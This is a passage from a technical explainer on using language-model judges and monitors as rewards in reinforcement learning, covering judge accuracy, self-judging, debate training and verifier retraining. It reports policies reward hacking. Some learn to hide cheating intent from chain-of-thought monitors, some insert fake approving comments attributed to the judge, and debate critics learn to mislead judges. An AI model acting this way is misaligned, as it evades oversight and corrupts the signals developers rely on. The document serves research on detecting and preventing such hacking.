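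Penalties also have to be large enough that cheating earns less than honest work, and how large depends on the monitor's accuracy. In this environment, working code earned 3.5 points and code that merely compiled earned 0.5. If a monitor is 90 per cent accurate, makes random errors and deducts 3 points for each attempt it flags, a cheating attempt earns 0.5 points nine times out of ten and 3.5 once, for an average of 0.8. Honest attempts that succeed 35 per cent of the time average 1.55 points, less 0.3 for false alarms, or 1.25. At 70 per cent accuracy, cheating averages 1.4 points and honest work 0.65. The two are equal at an accuracy of about 83 per cent, and a real monitor can start above that level and fall below it as the policy adapts.

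### When the monitor becomes a target

A monitor that affects the reward acts as another judge, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors too. In the coding environment, most runs with a simple penalty still ended in hacking, whether the monitor was a probe or a language model. Simulated monitors with random errors, which the policy could not exploit, did as well or better, even with the same or lower initial accuracy. Under the language-model monitor, the policy learned to make its cheating look innocent. It added explanations after the code in 29 per cent of cheating answers, compared with 5 per cent without a monitor.

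Stronger penalties reduced hacking more but increased the pressure to evade the monitor. In the most extreme setting, where the penalty was doubled and grew with the probe's score, 40 per cent of runs degenerated until almost all their answers were wrong.

Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that even a measure used only for early stopping comes under optimization pressure. That pressure should be much weaker than if the measure were used as a penalty in the reward, which would shape every update. Still, a developer who picks the best of 20 checkpoints favours those that the measure happens to overrate. Developers can reduce this problem further by choosing the checkpoint with one set of audited reports and evaluating it with another.

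The separation matters most for monitors that read the policy's reasoning. The experiment by Baker and colleagues showed that a model can learn to hide its intent once such a monitor affects the reward. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 therefore recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend that graders penalize attempts to exploit the training environment, and that a live monitoring system be able to pause a run automatically.

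Keeping the reasoning out of the reward takes care. Graders accidentally had access to the reasoning in some of OpenAI's earlier training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which mostly agrees with OpenAI's own analysis of the consequences. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

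Training with the judge may make the model's reasoning less revealing even if the judge never sees that reasoning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* cites experiments by Drori and colleagues in which penalties based only on a model's outputs had this effect. A developer who monitors the reasoning should therefore check periodically that it still exposes known exploits, for example by running the monitor on reports the analyst has already marked as unsound.

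## When the judge is no more capable than the policy

Most of the judges described so far had some advantage over the policy, such as greater size or access to the right answer. During a long run, the policy improves while a frozen judge does not, so the advantage shrinks. A developer training the strongest model available may have no judge more capable than the policy even at the start.

### Solving and checking

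A judge can match the policy at solving the task or at spotting errors. For the sales reports, this means either that the judge would write equally good reports or that it would notice as many unsound conclusions as the policy would if the policy graded them. The quality of the reward depends on the judge's skill at spotting errors, but developers usually know more about how well a model solves tasks.

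People usually hope that checking is easier than solving, so that a judge can mark work it could not have produced. This is true of a sudoku and of some parts of a sales report. It may take many attempts to think of a price rise as the explanation for a fall in revenue, but only one look at the table to see whether the price rose first. But to confirm that no other explanation fits the table better, the judge has to search for other explanations, which means doing the analysis again.

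*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on competition mathematics, mostly on open-ended problems such as proofs. Human experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and each model then marked its own solutions. On most problems, the models judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had got right when solving. The researchers take this as a sign that a judge may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks. However, this is an easy test to pass, because a judge that accepted every step would match the solver's share of correct steps.

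The error rates of individual judges are less encouraging. These follow from the averages in the paper:

| Judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% |

The weaker judges accepted almost everything. The judges' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, so a judge probably needs some of that ability to find errors at all.

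### Judges of about the policy's size

Wang's experiments on school mathematics, which the section on stronger judges described, varied the difference between judge and policy directly. One run paired the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a judge less than half its size, which solved 58.5 per cent of the test problems to the policy's 61 per cent. The results for that policy were:

| Judge | Size relative to policy | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
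|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4× | 55% | 99% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1× | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2× | 54% | 91% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2× | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5× | 22% | 54% | 61% |

No distinct effect appeared when the judge became smaller than the policy. Hacking reached a moderate level after about 18 steps with one of the two smallest judges and 17 with the other. Both judges ended up accepting almost everything, so the comparison could hardly have shown a difference in how deeply the policy fooled them. The smaller judge also came from a newer model family, which may have made up for its size.

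Across all 12 pairings, the depth of hacking had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and of −0.30 with its lead over the policy. These runs can't establish that the judge's own ability matters more. If it does, how exploitable a judge is depends mainly on its own errors, whether or not the policy has caught up, and developers should measure those errors instead of comparing model sizes.

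Some of them are easy to block. The smallest judge accepted 97 per cent of the wrong answers that broke off at the length limit, but a programmatic check in a hybrid reward could have rejected those answers.

### A policy trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used the same model as policy and judge. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K in two rounds, each with four steps:

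1. The model answers 128 questions four times each.
2. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the reference answer, and accepts scores of at least 0.5.
3. For each question with both kinds of verdict, the method pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one.
4. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs instead of GRPO's groups, makes the accepted answer more likely.

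The gold reference was an exact-match check on the final answer. Zhou calls it a hidden anchor because it was not available to the judge or the training process.

On the 1,319 test questions, averaged over three seeds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. This took only about a thousand rollouts, whereas the self-judging policy that Rentschler and Roberts trained collapsed late in a long run. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. Wrong answers also became more convincing to the original judge, which Zhou kept frozen and tested on 128 questions. The share it accepted rose from 65 to 89 per cent. In a control that rewarded exact matches, the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not grow, and accuracy rose by three points.

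Accuracy was low by design, because the policy had to answer in a short, fixed format with its reasoning switched off. When it could reason, accuracy was between 76 and 88 per cent and the gap was much smaller.

Models that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
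| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the seed with the mildest result, and the unanimous vote accepted 65 per cent on average over three seeds. Zhou attributes the failure to a blind spot that the judges share. Their errors do overlap, but this explains only a small part of the 55 per cent. The vote fails mainly because each judge accepts most of these wrong answers by itself. Three judges with the individual rates in the table would all accept 47 per cent of them even if their errors were independent.

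Using the unanimous vote as the reward raised the vote's acceptance of wrong answers from 41 to 73 per cent, and that of a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel from 56 to 85 per cent. In short runs where Gemma-3-12B trained on its own verdicts, three of five seeds showed hacking, with the pass rate rising without any gain in accuracy. The other two showed no sign of hacking.

### Judges that prefer answers like their own

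One reason to expect trouble from a self-judging policy is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour outputs that resemble its own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked for it in 37 models and nine kinds of task, without training any of them. They measured how much a judge would help if a model kept trying until the judge accepted an answer:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

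Suppose 60 per cent of a policy's answers are right. If a judge accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, 82 per cent of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 60 per cent of the wrong answers instead, the gain is only 9 points.

Models gained least from judging themselves, more from judging others in their family, and most from judging other families. Better solvers accepted more of their own family's wrong answers but slightly fewer of other families'. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models have little to gain because they already check their work. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96 per cent of answers, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. In training, once a policy has corrected every mistake it can recognise, an identical judge has only the unrecognised ones left to find.

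A judge from another model family is therefore a sensible default, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. A Qwen policy that Zhou trained against a Llama judge still ended with a gap of 0.40 between pass rate and accuracy, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for Qwen models that judged themselves. A judge's leniency can also matter more than its family. Before training, Gemma accepted more of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers than Qwen3-4B did.

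In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in any other model's. This could reflect self-preference, but GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's proofs, so those errors may have been harder to find.

### How wide the gap can get

In terms of the policy's accuracy a and the judge's false-positive rate f and false-negative rate r, the gap from the section on monitoring is

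gap = (1 − a) × f − a × r

Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. In the main experiment, the gap began at 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51, which matches the difference between the measured pass rate and accuracy. It ended at 0.735, which is 93 per cent of the maximum of 0.791. When the policy could reason, its accuracy was 0.836, so the maximum was 0.164, and the gap reached 0.086.

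The gap can't exceed the ceiling because a pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so finding a gap within the ceiling confirms nothing. How close the gap comes to the ceiling is more informative. Zhou also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on their own verdicts. The gap reached 76 per cent of the ceiling for the smallest model and about 90 per cent for the larger ones. Making the policy and the judge more capable together raised accuracy and so lowered the ceiling, but it did not keep the gap further below the ceiling.

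The ceiling also rises if training makes the policy less accurate. In Wang's runs with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the policy's accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent, which raised the ceiling from 0.67 to 0.98. The gap reached the new ceiling because the judge accepted every answer. The ceiling at the start of a run is therefore not a limit on the possible damage.

Rising accuracy can hide a failing judge in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that, with fixed error rates, a judge's pass rate overstates accuracy when accuracy is below f / (f + r) and understates it above that. Suppose the share of sound sales reports rises from 50 to 80 per cent while the judge's false-positive rate (f) doubles from 30 to 60 per cent and its false-negative rate (r) stays at 10 per cent. The gap between pass rate and accuracy falls from 10 points to 4, so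 the alarm described in the section on monitoring, which responds to a widening gap, would not go off even though each unsound report is now twice as likely to pass.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing that result with the policy's, which stayed in view throughout. False positives fell to 1.2 per cent, about one of the roughly 90 wrong answers in the test. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well on all 1,319 questions, and the judge still accepted 97 per cent of right answers.

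A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the problems that the policy gets wrong. Zhou puts that limit at 7 per cent, because the judge solved 93 per cent of the problems. The judge that received the first instruction had a false-positive rate of 71.9 per cent, ten times the limit, so it can't have been working independently. Zhou concludes that it was anchored, meaning that the answer it was shown influenced its own solution.

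The independent verdict also prevented reward hacking when used as the training reward. Across three seeds and two rounds, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

This is less reassuring than it first appears for a policy as capable as its judge, because the judge here was much better at the task. It had the same weights as the policy, but it solved 93 per cent of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning switched off, solved about 20 per cent. Part of the improvement may also come from the extra tokens available for reasoning. In the runs with Gemma, for instance, the independent solver had reasoning switched on and could write 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored answers directly could write 256.

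If the policy could reason as freely as the judge, the two would fail on many of the same problems. Suppose the judge solves only 20 per cent of the problems that the policy gets wrong. Its false-positive rate can then be at most 80 per cent. If the two give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, as Kim and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions, the judge accepts 48 per cent of the policy's wrong answers. The share would be lower for numerical answers, because more wrong answers are possible.

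Having the judge commit to its own solution first can backfire when the judge is no more capable than the policy. In a programming test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge selected one, and hidden tests checked whether it worked. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, committing first widened the gap from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first narrowed the gap from 0.38 to 0.23. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better, so skill beyond a certain level added little benefit.

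### What is left for open-ended conclusions

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if the policy's response contains a final answer to compare it with, and scientific conclusions rarely have one. Suppose the policy analyses a field trial and concludes that a fertiliser raised yields, mainly on sandy soil. The judge might already have concluded that yields rose most in the driest fields. Both could be true, or one could be an artefact of the other. The judge has to decide by weighing two pieces of prose, and a policy can learn to write prose that the judge prefers.

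Parts of the conclusion can still be compared. The judge could commit to short answers before it reads the report:

- Did yields rise, and by how much?
- Is the difference larger than the variation between untreated fields?
- Were the treated fields different before the trial began?

A report that contradicts these answers would lose reward. For the sales reports, the judge could commit to the month when revenue began to fall and to the product lines responsible. Code could answer some of these questions more reliably, so the judge's commitments are most useful for questions that have short answers but require some reading. Zhou mentions committed rubrics and executable tests as future work, but the experiments included neither.

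Checking the step from the facts to the conclusion is harder. One judge in *Hard2Verify* accepted a proof step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had made a general claim but shown it only for a single input. Even if the judge had first committed to the general claim, it could still have missed this gap. Similarly, a judge that also believes the fertiliser works will agree with the report's conclusion, whether or not the trial supports it. An equally capable policy and judge are likely to share such beliefs, and committing to a conclusion first makes the judge treat that agreement as a reason to accept the policy's answer.

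### How far a judge can replace gold labels

If the judge's verdicts are unreliable, a developer might hope to correct them with a few labels from an analyst. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much this can save. An analyst labels a random sample of reports as sound or unsound, and the judge marks those and as many others as the developer likes. The developer then estimates the share of sound reports as

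estimate = judge's acceptance rate on the other reports + average of (analyst's label − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones

The second term removes the judge's bias. A refined version of this estimate, which gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative, is the most precise of all unbiased estimates that treat the judge and the reports as black boxes. It makes each label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

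ρ² = b / (1 − b) × (p − m)² / (m × (1 − m))

Here b is the share of reports that are sound, p is the share of sound reports that the judge accepts, and m is the share of all reports that it accepts.

The main theorem assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the policy produces a sound report. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels, however many verdicts it gives. These are invented judges for a policy that writes 80 per cent sound reports:

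| Judge | Sound reports accepted | Unsound reports accepted | Agreement with the truth | 200 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 80% | 224 |
| Strict | 75% | 0% | 80% | 320 |
| Stronger | 95% | 5% | 95% | 746 |

The first two judges have the same agreement rate, but the lenient one saves very little, and training against a judge tends to produce lenience. The stronger judge does not meet the theorem's assumption.

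The theorem can start to apply as the policy improves, even if the judge doesn't change. If the judge agrees with the analyst on 85 per cent of reports, the theorem does not apply while 70 per cent of the policy's reports are sound, but it does once 90 per cent are. By the calculation in the section on monitoring, a reliable alarm for a ten-point fall needs about 400 labelled reports per audit. When the theorem applies, a judge could reduce that to 200 at best. Each checkpoint also needs new labels, because the judge's bias can change with the policy.

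In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found savings below a factor of two, except where leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares judges with human votes on 23 pairs of systems for which people had a clear preference. Each pair took at most 100 human votes to settle. Two of the five judges agreed with the human preference on 22 pairs after 25 verdicts. The other three failed to match it reliably on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, however many verdicts the study used, because more verdicts don't correct a judge's bias.

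The theorem compares skill at judging with skill at the task, which makes sense only if the two are about equally hard. Larger savings are possible where checking is much easier than doing the task, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge.

The theorem also doesn't show that an equally capable judge is useless for training. It concerns how precisely a developer can estimate an average, whereas training needs good reports to score higher than bad ones. If the lenient judge's errors were random, the policy would still learn from it, but more slowly. The theorem doesn't rule out hacking when the judge is stronger either, because it treats the policy as fixed, while training can change the policy to exploit the judge's errors.

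*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* also shows that a judge can rank a better policy below a worse one, which bears more directly on training. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and is right on 80. One policy is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and another is right on the same 80 and 15 more. The first agrees with the judge on 95 questions and the second on 85, so the better policy gets the lower score. A judge that commits to an answer first also rewards agreement with itself. It resists persuasion, but once the policy can solve problems that the judge can't, it penalises those correct answers and trains the policy to repeat the judge's mistakes.

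## Giving the judge more help as the policy improves

To keep up with an improving policy, a judge needs to gain effective strength. Effective strength is how well its verdicts match the truth when it has all the help available to it. A developer can increase it by adding an opponent that points out the policy's mistakes, letting the judge use more computation on each verdict, or training the judge on the cases that are hardest for it. The policy can supply some of this help. For example, if the opponent runs on the policy's weights, it may get better at finding flaws as the policy improves.

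### A debate in front of the judge

In debate training, one model answers a question, another attacks the answer, and the judge's verdict decides both models' rewards. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) expected verdicts to become more accurate as debaters improved, as long as their skill at refuting arguments grew along with their skill at making them.

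Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the idea at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems by itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the experiment covers the point where the policy overtakes its judge.

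One round of the debate works as follows:

1. The policy, acting as the solver, reasons in private and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acts as the critic. It sees the written solution but not the private reasoning, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both texts and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
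4. The solver's reward is r, the share of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six verdicts favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. About half of each batch trains the model as a solver, and the rest trains it as a critic. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded the policy for matching them.

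| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic raised the peak by 2.1 percentage points, which is 45 per cent of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the true answers. That share is uncertain because only one run used the true answers. If that run's real peak was 75.9 per cent, the low end of the paper's interval, the critic closed about two-thirds of the gap. Staying near the peak is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell which checkpoint was best.

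Kenton and colleagues also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is the ρ that limited the value of a judge's labels in the previous section. Suppose 70 per cent of solutions are right and the judge accepts 95 per cent of the right ones. The correlation is 0.61 if the judge also accepts 40 per cent of the wrong solutions, but only 0.23 if it accepts 80 per cent of them. With the judge alone, the correlation fell steadily while the reward rose, but it stayed stable for much longer when the critic was added.

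Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that pretended to come from the judge or an opponent. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained them 30 per cent of the way through the run, and almost all did by 60 per cent. In one example, the policy had to count the orders in which a secretary could type the letters left after lunch. It wrongly assumed that the ninth letter always comes first, got 128, and added approving remarks in the names of both the judge and the critic, and the judge accepted the answer. The judge's written evaluations also shrank during the run, from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the policy still took shortcuts late in training, but it did not develop the habit of inserting fake comments.

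The paper gives the length of its runs only as percentages, so readers cannot compare them with a run of a known number of steps. With the critic, accuracy levelled off after about 40 per cent of the run. Matches between earlier and later checkpoints suggested that both roles had stopped improving by then.

The result is harder to interpret because the solver also trained more slowly in the debate runs. For stability, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in those runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver. If the two effects multiply, the solver learned at about an eighth of the usual speed, and a habit that took 30 per cent of the run to spread without a critic would take 240 per cent with one. Training does not scale exactly this way, and slower learning alone would not obviously produce a higher peak. Still, a run with the judge alone at the lower learning rate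 would show how much of the stability comes from the critic.

### When the critic sways the judge

The critic also trains against the judge, so it can learn to exploit the judge's errors. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning.

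Even with the word limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and claimed that correct solutions contained catastrophic errors. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solver was wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle flaw.

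In a blog post about the experiment, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to tolerate a critic that lies, because the critic matters only through its effect on the solver. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first response. An overly aggressive critic mostly causes false negatives, which usually do less harm than false positives. But if the critic wins every time, the rewards are all equal and the solver learns nothing.

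A separate experiment shows that a solver can keep learning even when the critic misleads the judge. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic on an easier set of mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first critique and then call it wrong in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 steps, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver's accuracy still rose, likely because a better solution can earn more than others in its group even when the judge rejects most of them.

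Wells and colleagues also used the Qwen model as the judge, so the judge and the starting policy were equally capable. Accuracy rose about as fast without a critic as with one, because this judge could classify almost every solution correctly from the start. The test is therefore weak evidence about harder tasks where the judge makes many mistakes. It also used only one random seed.

Debate probably helps an equally capable judge only if the critic can detect errors that the judge misses. Kenton and colleagues cite a study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that starts as a copy of the judge has no such advantage at first, but training may give it one. In Google DeepMind's preliminary tests, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, which suggests the critic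 has to keep learning.

A better critic also has to convince the judge. When the researchers trained a critic on true labels just to classify solutions, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, progress was slow. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or it may have too rarely changed its verdict. A policy can therefore detect that a solution is wrong and still be unable to get the judge to mark it wrong.

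An extra turn, in which the solver answers the critic, can compensate for a weak judge. When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy hacked it faster. Adding a critic helped, and adding the solver's reply helped more. Accuracy was then almost as high as with the ordinary judge and a critic. The solver's reply made no difference with the ordinary judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested debates without training the debaters, also found no benefit from such replies.

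Nothing outside the debate keeps the verdicts accurate, so the method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, and on the two roles not cooperating to fool the judge. The compute needed per problem rises with the size of the policy, since the critic is as large as the solver, but the judge can stay small. All the training runs described here used mathematics with hidden answers. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used ten coding questions and selected among up to 20 attempts instead of training. A critic stopped the selected programs from becoming less accurate, but optimizing the critic as well brought no statistically significant gain.

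For the sales reports, a critic could point out that revenue began to fall before the price rise that the report gives as the cause. But sound conclusions are also easy to attack, because a critic can always suggest another cause. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may have much more trouble separating sound arguments from persuasive ones on such tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing this with small models, using a stronger judge outside the training as the reference, though exploits can fool that judge too, as the section on stronger judges showed.

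### Training the judge and the policy in turn

DeepSeek's system for writing mathematical proofs improves the judge itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, call the judge a verifier and the policy a generator. They built the judge in five steps:

1. They collected 17,503 proof problems from competitions and had an existing DeepSeek model write and revise proofs.
2. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.
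3. The judge learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. Its reward was 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|, provided that it used the right format.
4. Mathematicians then scored the judge's written analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores.
5. The judge trained further, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for its analysis.

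In the third step, the judge earns the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it made up the flaws it lists. The meta-verifier closes this loophole. After the fifth step, the average quality of the judge's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings as well as the reward, so some of the rise could come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than writing better analyses.

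The policy then trains against this judge. It has to write a proof and an assessment of that proof, and its reward is

R = 0.76 × (judge's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment)

The self-assessment scores well if the policy gives its proof the same score as the judge does and the meta-verifier finds its analysis sound. If the meta-verifier gives full marks, the rewards are:

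| Judge's score for the proof | Policy claims a perfect proof | Policy admits a fatal flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Admitting a fatal flaw earns the policy more reward only if the judge also finds the flaw. If the judge misses it, the admission lowers the policy's reward by 0.24. A weak judge can therefore train the policy to conceal its errors, so it is important to keep the judge's ability to find errors ahead of the policy's ability to hide them.

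Shao and colleagues alternate between training the judge and training the policy. In each round, they train the judge first, then start the policy from the judge's weights. The next judge starts from a model that combines the skills of both, so it inherits what the policy has learned. It may also inherit the policy's misconceptions, because the two models are always closely related.

### Labelling proofs by checking them many times

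As the policy improves, it writes proofs with flaws that the judge may not find in a single attempt. Shao and colleagues see these proofs as the best material for retraining the judge, but someone has to label them first. Experts need more and more time for this as the problems get harder and the errors subtler. The researchers began by showing the experts several of the judge's analyses for each proof, and then automated the process:

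1. The judge analyses the same proof n times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks m times whether the flaw is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that it received, that score becomes its label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to an expert or drop out of the data.

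This works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. If a single analysis has probability p of catching a flaw, the chance that at least one of n catches it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. As the policy's flaws become harder to find, p falls and the number of analyses needed per label rises roughly in proportion to 1/p. A 95 per cent chance of catching a flaw takes about 30 analyses at p = 10 per cent and about 300 at p = 1 per cent. The meta-verifier adds further model calls. If ten of 32 analyses report a flaw and the meta-verifier checks each of those ten five times, one label takes 82 calls.

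If the judge can never recognise a flaw, p is zero and more attempts don't help. The procedure then labels the proof as perfect, and training on that label teaches the judge to accept similar proofs. This is the danger described in the section on retraining.

In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they give no agreement rate and no separate figure for proofs labelled as perfect, where undetected flaws would be.

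The final results are more informative, because mathematicians marked the proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The proofs that experts accepted as complete had passed all 64 checks. When the system did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

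So after the judge and policy had trained against each other for several rounds, the judge could still distinguish good proofs from bad ones without a reference answer. Few other experiments provide such evidence for a judge and policy of equal capability. But this evidence comes from a few competition problems and heavily selected proofs. The paper doesn't compare the judge's scores with experts' marks during training, or the full method with a frozen judge, so it is unclear how much the retraining contributed. In another comparison, on 91 problems, the system beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro according to its own judge, a test that favours a policy trained to satisfy that judge.

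The method's anchor comes from the experts' early scores for proofs and analyses. A developer could ask analysts to score sales reports in the same way. However, while a proof should contain everything a reader needs to check it, a sales report can be wrong because it omits something that 64 readings wouldn't reveal, such as a competitor that opened next door.

### Longer reasoning and repeated verdicts

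Developers can also give the judge more computation without retraining it. In *Hard2Verify*, the benchmark of expert-marked proof steps from the previous section, Pandit and colleagues compared having a judge reason for longer with having it give repeated verdicts. They scored each judge by the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps it accepts and the share of incorrect steps it rejects, so a judge that accepts every step scores zero.

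Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7 to 70.9 and gpt-oss-120B's from 61.5 to 74.6. GPT-5 improved by 12.3 per cent of its starting score. Taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 verdicts from gpt-oss-20B at low effort barely changed the result. The researchers suggest that a judge has to check each step of a proof in turn, so spending more time on each step helps more than reading the proof quickly several times.

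This seems to contradict DeepSeek's approach, which depends on repeated checks, but the two combine the verdicts differently. These are the chances that 15 independent attempts catch a flaw:

| Chance that one attempt catches the flaw | Majority of 15 catches it | At least one of 15 catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | less than 0.01% | 79% |
| 30% | 5% | 99.5% |
| 60% | 79% | more than 99.9% |

A majority vote makes the judge's usual verdict more consistent, even when that verdict is wrong. Rejecting a proof on a single objection catches far more flaws but also raises more false alarms. If each attempt invents a flaw in a sound proof 5 per cent of the time, 54 per cent of sound proofs will receive at least one objection in 15 attempts. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is meant to filter out these false objections. A developer who uses repeated verdicts therefore also needs a reliable way to check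 the objections.

More structure helps only if the judge is capable enough to use it. Pandit and colleagues asked judges to find the first wrong step, either by naming it directly or by marking every step right or wrong. Marking every step raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but it lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6.

The policy's progress also offsets some of the benefit. Three judges in the study found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, than in those by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a judge may need more computation just to maintain its error rate as the policy improves. However, the benchmark's solutions are fixed, so the study didn't test judges against a policy that was learning to exploit them.

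In actual training, judges that reasoned longer resisted hacking better in the Meta and Yale experiments, and Google DeepMind's judge became easier to hack when the researchers removed its reasoning. But even with more computation, the judge still relies only on its own ability. A judge that chooses how long to reason may also not use the computation available. The Google DeepMind judge's evaluations, for example, shrank to a sixth of their original length. A developer should record how much the judge writes at each step and run an audit if the amount falls steadily.

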